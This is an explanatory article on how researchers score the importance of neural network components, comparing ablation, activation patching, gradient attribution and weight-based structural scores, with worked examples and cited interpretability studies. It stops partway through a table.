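# Can structural analysis predict which parts of a neural network matter better than ablation or gradients?

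## What does it mean to score a component's importance?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the function performs a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody chooses what each part of the network will do, so people often have to find out which parts matter. Engineers prune networks, deleting parts to make them smaller and faster, and need to know which parts they can remove. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computation a network has learned, and need to know which parts to study. Both groups usually score each part and rank the parts by score.

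A part's importance score can come from an experiment that disables the part and measures how much worse the network performs. It can also come from derivatives, which estimate that damage without disabling anything, or from the network's structure, such as the size of a part's weights, its place in the graph of connections, or how closely its activity tracks that of other parts. Structural analysis is attractive because it often takes little compute and sometimes needs no data. Whether it finds the parts that matter depends largely on how "matter" is defined, and different definitions give different answers even in a network of four units.

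### The components of a transformer

Most recent work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. The stream holds one vector for each token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth a position's vector is the sum of its original token vector and everything earlier layers have added there. After the last layer, a matrix converts each vector into logits, one raw score for each possible next token.

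Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a proportion for each token so far, uses these proportions to average what it reads at those positions, and writes the result at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream. Every layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a bank of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function to get a single number (its activation), and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the stream. The entries of the fixed vector are the neuron's outgoing weights. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a model with 50 layers and a 10,000-dimensional stream has about two million neurons.

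A component can be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in a weight matrix. In older work on image networks, it is usually a feature map, the output of one filter across the whole image. Transformer components add their outputs to a sum, so deleting one just means leaving out its term. Predicting the effect is harder, because every later layer takes the sum as input and responds to it nonlinearly.

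### Ablation, patching, gradients and weights

Write L for the loss, a measure of error averaged over some set of inputs, and h for a component's output. The most direct score is the ablation effect:

ablation effect = L(h replaced by 0) − L(intact)

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, measured this for attention heads by multiplying each head's output by a variable ξ, set to 1 normally and to 0 to turn the head off. Researchers also replace a component's output with its average (mean ablation) or with its output on another input (resample ablation), and the choice of replacement can change the result. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that testing heads one at a time takes one evaluation of the network per head, which means 144 evaluations for BERT, a language model with 12 layers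 of 12 heads.

Activation patching is similar to ablation but more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

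patching effect = m(h replaced by h′) − m(intact)

Here h′ is the component's output on the contrasting prompt, and m is a measure of the answer, such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Components that deal with English, or with landmarks in general, behave alike on both prompts and so score near zero. Patching from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run shows whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. One can also patch in the opposite direction, which shows whether the component's activation from the Colosseum run is sufficient to restore the behaviour in the Louvre run.

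Both methods need a fresh run for every component. Gradients avoid this. One backward pass through the network yields the derivative of the loss with respect to every internal quantity, and multiplying derivative by activation gives a score:

gradient score = |h × ∂L/∂h|

The derivative is the slope of the loss at the component's current output, and h is the distance from that output to zero, so their product is a straight-line estimate of how zero ablation would change the loss. For a head or a feature map, h is a vector and the product sums over its entries. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derived it as the first term of a Taylor expansion. The head score of Michel and colleagues is the same quantity, derived by differentiating the loss with respect to the switch ξ. They took the absolute value on each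 input before averaging, because otherwise the inputs on which a head helps would cancel those on which it hurts. With h′ − h in place of h, the product estimates the patching effect, and researchers call this attribution patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses an approximation of this kind for its large-scale analysis because it scores all components at once.

A very simple structural score is the size of a component's outgoing weights:

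weight score = √(w₁² + w₂² + … )

where the w's are the entries of the vector that the component writes. Computing it means reading the weights and nothing else. Variants differ in which weights they count. Molchanov and colleagues used the mean squared weight of the filter that produces a feature map, which makes theirs a score of incoming weights. More elaborate methods decompose whole weight matrices into singular directions, the directions along which a matrix stretches its input by distinct amounts, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) places several of these in a separate line of research that uses geometric structure for discovery.

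### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People who favour structural scores often praise them for requiring less than other methods, which can mean several things. A score is gradient-free if it uses no derivatives. It is data-free if it doesn't require running inputs through the network. It is intervention-free if it doesn't require switching off or overwriting any component. It is task-independent if it doesn't require choosing a behaviour, a set of correct answers or a loss.

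| Score | Gradient-free | Data-free | Intervention-free | Task-independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, loss on a task | yes | no | no | no |
| Activation patching | yes | no | no | no |
| Gradient × activation | no | no | yes | no |
| Information that a unit's activation carries about the correct label | yes | no | yes | no |
| Correlation of a unit's activation with other units | yes | no | yes | yes, given the inputs |
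| Size of outgoing weights | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Structural scores are computed without gradients or interventions, though some, such as correlations between units, still need data. Ablation doesn't use gradients either, so avoiding gradients doesn't give a method an advantage over it. If structural scores outperform gradients in an experiment, we still don't know whether they outperform interventions such as ablation.

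The last column depends partly on the set-up. One can ablate a component without naming a task, by comparing the model's whole output distribution on ordinary text before and after. Task-independence also may not be a virtue. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) measured the contributions of all 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model in which each of 32 layers holds eight alternative MLP blocks ("experts") and a router sends each token to some of them. In layers 0 to 5, the same experts mattered for arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities. Agreement between those domains dropped sharply in the later layers, so a single score for each later expert cannot be right for all three.

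### A network with four units

Suppose a network's output is

y = min(1, a + b) + 0.3c + 2d

where a, b, c and d are the activations of four units and a larger y is better. On all the data that anyone has, a = b = c = 1 and d = 0, so y = 1.3. Units a and b are redundant, since their joint signal saturates at 1 and either alone is enough to saturate it. Unit d is dormant. It has a large weight and never fires.

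The redundant pair comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses it to show how scores for a network's inputs go wrong. One neuron with the standard rectifying nonlinearity, max(0, x), is enough to build it, because min(1, a + b) equals 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b).

| Score | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
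| Single zero ablation (fall in y) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Outgoing weight | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

Setting either a or b to zero leaves y at 1.3, because the other still saturates the signal. Removing c lowers y by 0.3, and removing d changes nothing because d was already zero. Multiplying each unit's gradient by its activation gives the same scores. The saturated signal is flat at a + b = 2, so a and b each score 0 × 1 = 0, while c scores 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and d scores 2 × 0 = 0. But ablating a and b together lowers y by 1, more than three times the drop from removing c, the only unit that either method scores above zero.

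Trained networks contain such groups. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers of 20 components each to sort lists of integers, and tested them on lists longer than those in training. Some components had large gradients but little effect when ablated. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of a network's components of this type at once lowered it by 43.8. Ye reports this as a 14-fold excess, which overstates it because the joint loss is divided by the loss from a single component. The joint loss is at most about seven times the sum of the single losses. That average effect is still large, but one of the ten networks showed no excess, losing 9 points for each component removed singly and 14 when they were removed together.

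The Shapley value, an idea from the theory of cooperative games, is a way to share credit inside such groups. Start with every unit off, switch the units on one at a time, and note how much y rises as each comes on. Do this for every possible order and average. Unit a adds 1 if it comes before b and nothing if it comes after, and each happens in half of the 24 orders, so a gets 0.5. So does b. Unit c always adds 0.3 and d always adds 0. For N components the formula, in the version that *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies to neurons, is

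φ(i) = (1/N) × the sum, over all sets S of other components, of [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(N−1, |S|)

where V(S) is the network's performance with only the components in S switched on, |S| is the number of components in S, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size.

Shapley values add up to the total, here 1.3. Two components that contribute identically to every set get equal credit, a component that never contributes gets none, and the credits for a sum of two performance measures are the sums of the credits for each. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) restates the result that no other way of dividing the total has all of these properties. Computing the values exactly requires every subset of components. Four units have only 16 subsets, but BERT's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³, so for real networks researchers estimate the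 values from a sample of subsets.

The weight score ranks a and b above c, which single ablation and gradients both failed to do. But it also ranks d first, because an outgoing weight measures what a unit would do to the output if it fired, not whether it fires. (The plain derivative of y, not multiplied by activation, has the same flaw and gives d a score of 2.) Dixit and colleagues found that this weakness depends on training. In small networks that classify handwritten digits, they compared each hidden neuron's Shapley value with the average size of its incoming and outgoing weights. The two had almost no correlation when the network had about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, and training did not penalize large weights. With such a penalty, especially L1, the correlation was high at every network size. This fits the four-unit example, since a weight penalty would shrink an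 unused weight like d's 2.

Interventions can detect redundancy too, as the reverse patch shows. It starts from a run in which all four units are zero and restores one unit at a time. Restoring a or b alone raises y by 1, restoring c raises it by 0.3, and restoring d has no effect. This takes exactly as many runs as single ablation, detects the redundant pair, and correctly gives d no importance. But it misses components when a behaviour needs two of them together (an AND, where the a–b pair is an OR). Heimersheim and Nanda show that in this case restoring either one alone achieves nothing, while removing either one breaks the behaviour.

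### Comparing two rankings

To say how well one score agrees with another, researchers mostly use Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the N components by each score, take the difference d between each component's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (N(N² − 1))

ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tied components each get the average of the ranks their group spans, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

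In the four-unit network, the weight score has a rank correlation of −0.82 with single ablation and −0.33 with the Shapley value. Without the dormant unit, the correlation with single ablation is −1, a fully reversed ranking, and the correlation with the Shapley value is +1, a perfect match. The weight score is the same throughout, so these differences come only from the choice of target and the set of components.

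The effect also appears in full-scale networks. Molchanov and colleagues compared gradient scores with measured ablation effects in VGG-16, an image classifier with 4,224 feature maps, which had been further trained on bird species. The rank correlation was 0.73 within single layers but only 0.14 across all layers, because the scale of raw gradient scores varies with depth. After they rescaled the scores layer by layer, the correlation across all layers rose to 0.73. Quoting any of these numbers without saying which comparison it came from would be misleading.

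Rank correlation gives every component equal weight, including the many that hardly matter. Researchers who only care about the most important components often report top-k overlap, the share of one score's k highest components that are also among the other's k highest. The baseline is k/N, the average overlap between two random choices of k components from N. In the example, with k = 2, the top components are a and b by Shapley value, and d and either a or b by weight score. The overlap is one half, the same as the baseline.

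### What "better than ablation" can mean

If the quantity to predict is the loss from zeroing one component on a given dataset, then single zero ablation on that dataset measures it directly. Its rank correlation with the target is 1 by definition, so a structural score can at best tie. Molchanov and colleagues acknowledged this by calling the measured ablation effect the "oracle" and judging every score that takes less compute by its agreement with it. A structural score can therefore beat ablation only by predicting a different target better or by using less compute.

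Joint removal is one such target, and single ablation has already done worse than gradient scores at predicting it. Michel and colleagues pruned growing numbers of heads from BERT and from a translation model, starting with either the lowest gradient scores or the lowest single-ablation effects. The gradient order gave better results, and it let them remove about 40% of BERT's heads and 20% of the translation model's with no noticeable harm. Single ablation did worse even though, for the translation model, they had measured its effects on the same test set that they used to judge the pruned network. Noise may be part of the explanation. In one part of that model, only 8 of 96 heads changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and four of those changes were improvements, so much of the ablation order was probably arbitrary. Redundant pairs like a and b would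 add to the problem, since single ablation marks both heads in a pair as safe to delete.

Molchanov and colleagues used an oracle that measured how the loss changed when they removed each feature map from VGG-16 on its own. They pruned the network in order of the signed change, which first removes the maps that lower the loss most when deleted, and again in order of the absolute change, which first removes the maps that affect the loss least. The absolute order preserved more accuracy, so knowing the exact effect of removing each map alone was not enough to determine which maps to remove together.

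A score can also aim to predict a component's importance on new inputs. If d starts firing on data that nobody has tested, removing it has an effect of 2, and the weight score was already correct about it. When Michel and colleagues repeated their head ablations on text from a different domain, the effects correlated with the original ones at above 0.5, and the heads whose removal did the most damage tended to be the same. This leaves some room for another score to do better than ablation, but not much in identifying the most important heads.

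A component's importance can also be measured by how well the network performs without it after retraining. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports a case where this gives a very different result from ablation. The networks label each position of a simulated genomic sequence, and certain blocks extend how much of the sequence a network can use at each position. Deleting those blocks from a trained network lowered accuracy by 0.3511. A network trained from scratch without them was only 0.0423 less accurate than the full network, about an eighth of that drop, because it learned to get most of the same context from its normalisation layers. An engineer who plans to retrain after pruning needs the second figure, which ablation estimates poorly.

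Ablating two million neurons one at a time takes two million evaluations, each over a whole dataset, so a structural score that matched ablation only moderately well could still be worth having for the compute it saves. But gradients already save most of that compute, because they score every component with roughly the computation of one training step. A structural score saves little compared with gradients, so it has to be more accurate or work where there is no data or no task to differentiate.

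## How far can ablation be trusted as the yardstick?

When researchers call a structural score accurate, they usually mean that its ranking agrees with an ablation ranking, so the test can be no better than the ablation. If two reasonable ways of ablating the same components give rankings that correlate at only 0.6, as can happen, a structural score that matches one perfectly will correlate at only 0.6 with the other. An ablation score depends on what value replaces the component, whether the code disables the right thing, which metric measures the damage, and how the rest of the network responds.

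### What each replacement removes

Later layers still need an input, so ablation replaces a component's output with zero, its average value, or (in resample ablation) its value on another input chosen at random.

Suppose a component outputs h = 1 on half of all inputs and h = 3 on the other half. Later layers square h, so the network outputs 1 or 9. Let the damage from ablating the component be the average squared difference between the ablated network's output and the intact network's output.

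| Replacement | Value that later layers receive | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 41 |
| Resample | 1 or 3 at random | 32 |
| Mean | 2 | 17 |
| Best constant | √5, about 2.24 | 16 |

All four replacements remove the same information from later layers, namely which half an input came from. *Shannon observables* (2025) proves more generally that if the replacement is statistically independent of everything else, removing a source raises the uncertainty about the output by the same number of bits whatever the replacement is. So missing information can't explain why the damage here is 41 with zero and 16 with the best constant. The rest of the damage comes from how later layers process the value they receive.

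Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two sources of damage deletion, the loss of what the component conveyed about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of false information. A resampled value can make the network treat the input as a different one, as happens half the time in the example. A replacement can also contradict what the other components convey, which puts later layers in a state that never arose in training, so they were never trained to handle it.

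The replacements also give different scores to components whose output never varies. If h were 3 on every input, mean and resample ablation would change nothing and score the component at 0, while zero ablation would score it at 81. An engineer who plans to delete the component outright needs the score of 81. A researcher looking for the parts that process the input would probably prefer the score of 0, since a component with a constant output acts as a fixed bias.

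### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that a component's importance is the gap between the full model and the best the model could do without that component, with everything else left as it is. Write f(x) for the model's output on input x, f(x; a) for its output when the component's value is fixed at a, and D for a measure of how far apart two outputs are (they use the KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions). Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant

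a* = the value of a that minimises g(a), where g(a) = the average over x of D(f(x; a), f(x))

and the component's score is g(a*).

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant, a*. The damage is g(0) for zero ablation and g(mean) for mean ablation. Resample ablation draws the replacement independently of the input, so its damage is the average of g over the values that the component takes. None of these can be lower than g(a*), because g(a*) is the minimum of g and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Since the best constant also conveys nothing about the input, Li and Janson attribute all of the damage above g(a*) to spoofing.

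They measured the excess in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on indirect object identification. In this task, the model should complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They scored every attention head and MLP block in several ways and compared each ranking with one from counterfactual ablation, a form of activation patching that replaces a component's value with the one it has when the names in the prompt are changed at random.

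| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this damage (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

So for the median component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. The inflation varied across components, so it also affected their ranking. Zero ablation agreed with counterfactual ablation much less than the other replacement methods did. On this task, testing a structural score against zero ablation would therefore mean comparing it with quite a different ranking than testing it against counterfactual ablation.

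The proof shows only that optimal ablation gives the lowest number, not that it is the true yardstick. The 0.907 measures agreement with another kind of ablation, which needs matched pairs of prompts and can leak information because the replacement value still depends on the original prompt. Li and Janson's other evidence comes from circuits, sets of components and connections that researchers claim carry out one behaviour. Researchers had worked out a circuit for the names task by hand. When Li and Janson ablated everything outside the circuit with optimal constants, the best circuit their search found at the same size had 29% lower loss than the hand-made one. Under the other replacements, automatic searches found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% lower loss. Of the four methods they compared, only optimal ablation doesn't make the hand-made circuit look badly wrong. That is a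 reasonable argument for optimal ablation if the hand-made circuit is roughly right.

Li and Janson also concede some problems. A component that always conveys strong, exact information may have no neutral value, so some spoofing can remain. An optimised constant might also activate a mechanism that the model wasn't using for the task, which would make the score too low. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste a network's capacity. The method also takes a lot of computation. There is no formula for a*, so they search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Plain ablation needs no derivatives and no optimisation for each component.

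### Wrong hooks and insensitive metrics

Some ablation scores are wrong simply because the code doesn't ablate what it is supposed to. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing implementation of head ablation in GPT-2 small and found that it didn't ablate heads.

Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 attention layer produces 64 numbers. The layer joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection. Each of the resulting 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream, can contain contributions from all 12 heads. The faulty code attached its hook (a function that edits activations as the model runs) to the layer's output, after the projection. It zeroed the first 64 numbers to ablate the first head, the next 64 to ablate the second, and so on, but each slice was an arbitrary part of the heads'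 combined output. The correct hook zeroes the same slice before the projection, where it contains only one head's output.

Huang ran both versions on a copying task, in which the model sees four common words, then the first three again, and should produce the fourth. The head effects from the two versions had a Pearson correlation (which compares the values themselves) of 0.057 and a rank correlation of 0.110. The two versions shared none of their top five heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001. The faulty code runs without errors and produces plausible-looking scores, so a structural score that didn't match them would seem inaccurate.

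The metric can also hide the effects of ablation. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right, and no ablation can push accuracy below zero, so by that measure every head is unimportant for arithmetic. On the copying task it got 99.5% right. Ablating an important head there might lower the probability of the right word but leave it the model's top prediction, so accuracy would not change. Huang therefore scored heads by the log-probability of the correct answer, which can still change when accuracy is at zero or near 100%.

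With the correct hook and this metric, the results held up on held-out examples. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws of five heads matched the selected five (p = 0.001), nor did any of the 1,000 layer-matched draws.

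The evidence that these heads matter for copying in particular was weaker. Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying and again compared the selected heads with random ones. The selected heads had the larger difference, but about 8% of random draws had one at least as large (p = 0.078). In a rerun with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. So these heads affect copying far more than random heads do, but much of the effect may be general disruption. In DistilGPT2, the same test supported an effect specific to copying (p = 0.001). All of these experiments used zero ablation, and Huang notes that some of the measured effect could come from the unnatural zero itself.

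A comparison group can change how we interpret an ablation. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used circuit analysis to find heads that became active when a model learned to reason at length, and zeroed between five and ten of them at a time. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. Zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions lowered the score to zero on the AIME and all three other benchmarks. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3%, and zeroing either of the comparison groups raised it too. Park and colleagues treat the drop in the smaller model as evidence that the selected heads carry out reasoning. The ablation gives that claim little support, because the AIME drop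 was only one problem and zeroing the trivia heads did far more damage.

### Self-repair

Even a correctly placed ablation with a sensitive metric can understate what a component does, because later components may compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traces the discovery to the names task in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues described it in 2022 as "backup behavior". Self-repair differs from the redundancy in the four-unit network, where unit b does exactly the same thing whether or not unit a is present, because the later component's output changes when the earlier one is removed.

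Detecting it requires a second measure of importance, the direct effect. Because the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, the logit for a given token is (nearly) a sum of contributions, one from each component:

direct effect of component i on token y = w(y) · c(i)

where c(i) is what the component adds to the stream and w(y) is the direction in the stream that raises the logit of y, with the model's final rescaling step held fixed. The direct effect counts only what goes straight from the component to the output. The ablation effect also includes everything that happens along the way, as later components read the change and respond to it.

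In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared each layer's direct effect on a language model's top answer with the effect of ablating that layer. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated each layer using values resampled from 15 other prompts, because single resamples gave noisy results. The direct effect was larger than the ablation effect for most prompts and layers, and outside the late layers the two had little correlation. The researchers had expected ablation to have the larger effect, because it removes a layer's direct effect and may also remove information that later layers use.

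To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer and then measured the direct effect of every other layer again. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than it had in the intact model. When they ablated layer 18, for instance, layer 20 took over part of its role, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect. The late MLP layers, which had lowered the answer's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation, which offset more of the damage. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages backups, can't explain these changes because the model was trained without it.

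Whole layers are large things to remove, so the effect might have been a reaction to an unusually drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads, on ordinary text, in several families of models. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in Pythia-1B showed this kind of partial repair when measured on a million tokens of the model's training data, and it was common in the later layers of the other models.

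Self-repair can reorder components as well as shrink their ablation scores, because it doesn't restore the same share of every head's effect. Rushing and Nanda found that the share differed between heads and, for the same head, from token to token. On some tokens the later components overcorrected, so the model did better without the head. They also show a head in Pythia-410M that has large direct effects on some tokens, yet its direct effect on a token has no clear relation to how that token's logit changes when the head is ablated.

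Part of the repair, possibly 30%, doesn't come from any attention head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length, a step called layer normalisation. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so replacing it tends to shorten the stream. The divisor falls to a smaller value S′, and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

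change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the stream shrinks enough to make S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor masks more than half of the head's contribution.

The size of this distortion depends on what replaces the ablated output, which may be another reason to distrust zero ablation. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, the divisor shrank on about 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the same layer could raise the logit of the correct token even where that head had been helping.

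Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, recommends measuring the margin instead of the raw logit. The margin is the correct token's logit minus its strongest competitor's, so any shift common to all logits cancels out. Rescaling by S/S′ changes the margin's size but not its sign, so it can't by itself change the model's answer. The choice of measure mattered little in the model Oskin trained for the study, which has the same architecture as GPT-2 small. But on some models by other developers, the raw logit and the margin disagreed in up to 45% of cases about whether a removal had helped or hurt.

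Oskin also removed several components at once, where a component is a single neuron or one channel of an attention head. The direct effects predict exactly how far the logit would fall if nothing else changed. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest contributions lowered the logit by 42%, 50% and 47% of the predicted amount, and the remaining components made up the difference. Removing the top components together therefore doesn't eliminate self-repair, at least up to 64 of the model's 46,080 components.

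The effect measured after self-repair correctly predicts what will happen if a head is deleted, since the pruned network will repair itself too, but it understates what the head does in the intact network. The direct effect isn't a general substitute, because it misses effects that pass through later components. An early head that only prepares information for later heads could have a direct effect near zero and still be indispensable. A structural score based on how strongly a component writes towards the output resembles a direct effect, so it might disagree with ablation because of self-repair and not because it misjudges the component's role in the intact network.

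### Removing more can do less damage

Many uses of ablation assume that damage only accumulates, so that if removing ten components breaks a prediction, removing those ten and an eleventh will too. Oskin tested this assumption. For each prediction, he ranked the components by their contribution to the predicted token and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked components whose removal changes the model's answer. Bisection can find this set quickly by removing the top half of the list, then the top quarter or three quarters depending on the result, and so on. But bisection is only valid if removing more of the list never restores an answer that removing less of it broke.

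Removing more components sometimes restores the original answer. Across four models, the assumption failed on between 11% and 28% of the predictions that any removal could change. For example, suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 6, with 3 coming from component p, 2 from component q and 1 from everything else. Component q takes p's output as input, and contributes −2 instead of +2 when p is missing. Removing p leaves a margin of −2 + 1 = −1, so the answer changes. Removing q as well leaves +1, so the original answer returns. Oskin gives a similar explanation for the real cases. Components share many of their inputs, so removing the top-ranked ones changes what the lower-ranked ones compute, and the ranking no longer describes the network that remains.

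Bisection was more reliable than those percentages suggest. It still found the true minimum on 84% to 100% of predictions, depending on the model, because a search can skip over the irregular stretch. When it missed, it overshot, by as many as 25 components in Llama-3.2-1B. Each model had only 25 to 37 usable predictions, which is enough to show that the assumption is unsafe, but the exact rates could easily be several points off.

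The opposite test, which ablates everything except a chosen set, is less reliable. Oskin kept progressively larger parts of a graph of connected components and checked whether the model still gave its original answer. As the kept part grew, Llama-3.2-1B gave its original answer on 12%, 12%, 0% and 38% of predictions. If a set of components were enough to produce the answer, adding more of the graph should not stop it. Oskin attributes this to the test, since ablating nearly everything puts the network in a state far from any it was in during training, and how far depends on which components remain. Removing only a few components disturbs the model much less, so ablation is more trustworthy as a test of whether components are necessary than of whether they are sufficient.

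### The case for keeping ablation

Despite these problems, ablation has an advantage over gradient and structural scores because it changes the component and observes what the network then does. Li and Janson criticise gradients as inherently local, which is a weakness in a highly nonlinear model. Gradient and structural scores could still predict importance very well, but checking their predictions requires an intervention. Researchers also found most of the problems above by running more interventions. McGrath and colleagues discovered the Hydra effect by ablating a layer and measuring the others, and Oskin found the failures of bisection by trying removals of every length.

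Many ablation results are also stable. When Huang ranked all 144 heads on each half of the copying data, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.974. With a correct hook and a graded metric, sampling noise had very little effect on the ranking, so it could not explain the low agreement of a structural score that reached only 0.5 against that ranking. In Oskin's model, removing up to 128 random components changed no more than 5% of predictions, while removing the 128 with the largest contributions changed nearly all of them.

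Results also often hold when the replacement changes. Oskin removed the same high-contribution components with zero, mean and resample ablation, and the rates at which the predictions changed were within seven percentage points of one another. All three methods remove a component's strong contribution to the answer. But these components were already expected to matter, and the result doesn't show that the three replacements would put the middle of a ranking in the same order. The best evidence here on whole rankings is Li and Janson's comparison on the names task, where mean, resample and optimal ablation all had correlations above 0.8 with counterfactual ablation, while zero ablation had a correlation of 0.590. The comparison covers one task in one small model, but it suggests that a structural score tested only against zero ablation could look much more or less accurate than it would with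 a different replacement.

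## How closely do gradient scores match ablation and patching?

Gradient scores already avoid most of the compute that ablation requires, so how much structural scores can add depends on how closely gradient scores match ablation results. In practice the match ranges from very close to almost none, depending on what the component feeds into, which gradient method the researchers use, and whether their code computes the right gradient.

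### A straight-line estimate of patching

Take one component and hold everything else about the input fixed. The measure m is then a function of the component's output alone, and a Taylor expansion around the value h that the component actually takes gives

m(h′) = m(h) + (h′ − h) · ∂m/∂h + terms in the square and higher powers of (h′ − h)

Moving m(h) to the left-hand side turns that side into the patching effect. Attribution patching keeps the first term on the right and drops the rest:

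attribution score = (h′ − h) · ∂m/∂h

This equals the earlier gradient score, apart from its sign, when h′ = 0, and it approximates mean ablation when h′ is the component's average.

One forward pass on each prompt gives h and h′ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the derivatives. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as much computation. The gap is larger for neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B.

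Both works recommend using the scores as a filter and then actually patching the highest-scoring components. A false positive then requires one extra forward pass. False negatives do more harm because a component that wrongly scores near zero never gets patched.

The dropped terms grow at least as fast as the square of the step from h to h′, so the estimate should be more accurate for components with small contributions. Nanda found that it worked decently for the outputs of attention heads and badly for the whole residual stream. Because the estimate is linear, the score of a group of heads in one layer is the sum of their individual scores. It therefore can't detect redundancy within the group, such as the redundancy between a and b in the four-unit network.

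*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) applied the approximation to edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another's input. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge and prunes the lowest-scoring ones. Averaged over the paper's tasks, EAP recovered circuits better than existing automated searches, which do the actual patching. Recovery was measured by agreement with circuits that researchers had already described, rather than with patching effects, and those circuits are a questionable standard.

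### Saturated attention

A head decides how much to read from each position by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at every position so far. The softmax function turns these match scores into proportions that add up to 1. If only one key changes, the proportion p for its position follows an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is that key's match score, measured relative to the other keys. Suppose s is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the contrasting prompt, and the answer's logit difference is m = 3p. Patching the key lowers p from 0.998 to 0.119 and changes m by −2.63. But the curve is nearly flat at s = 6, where its slope is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts 3 × 0.0025 × (−8) = −0.06. The estimate is about 45 times too small.

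| Method | Estimated change in m |
|---|---|
| Actual patch | −2.63 |
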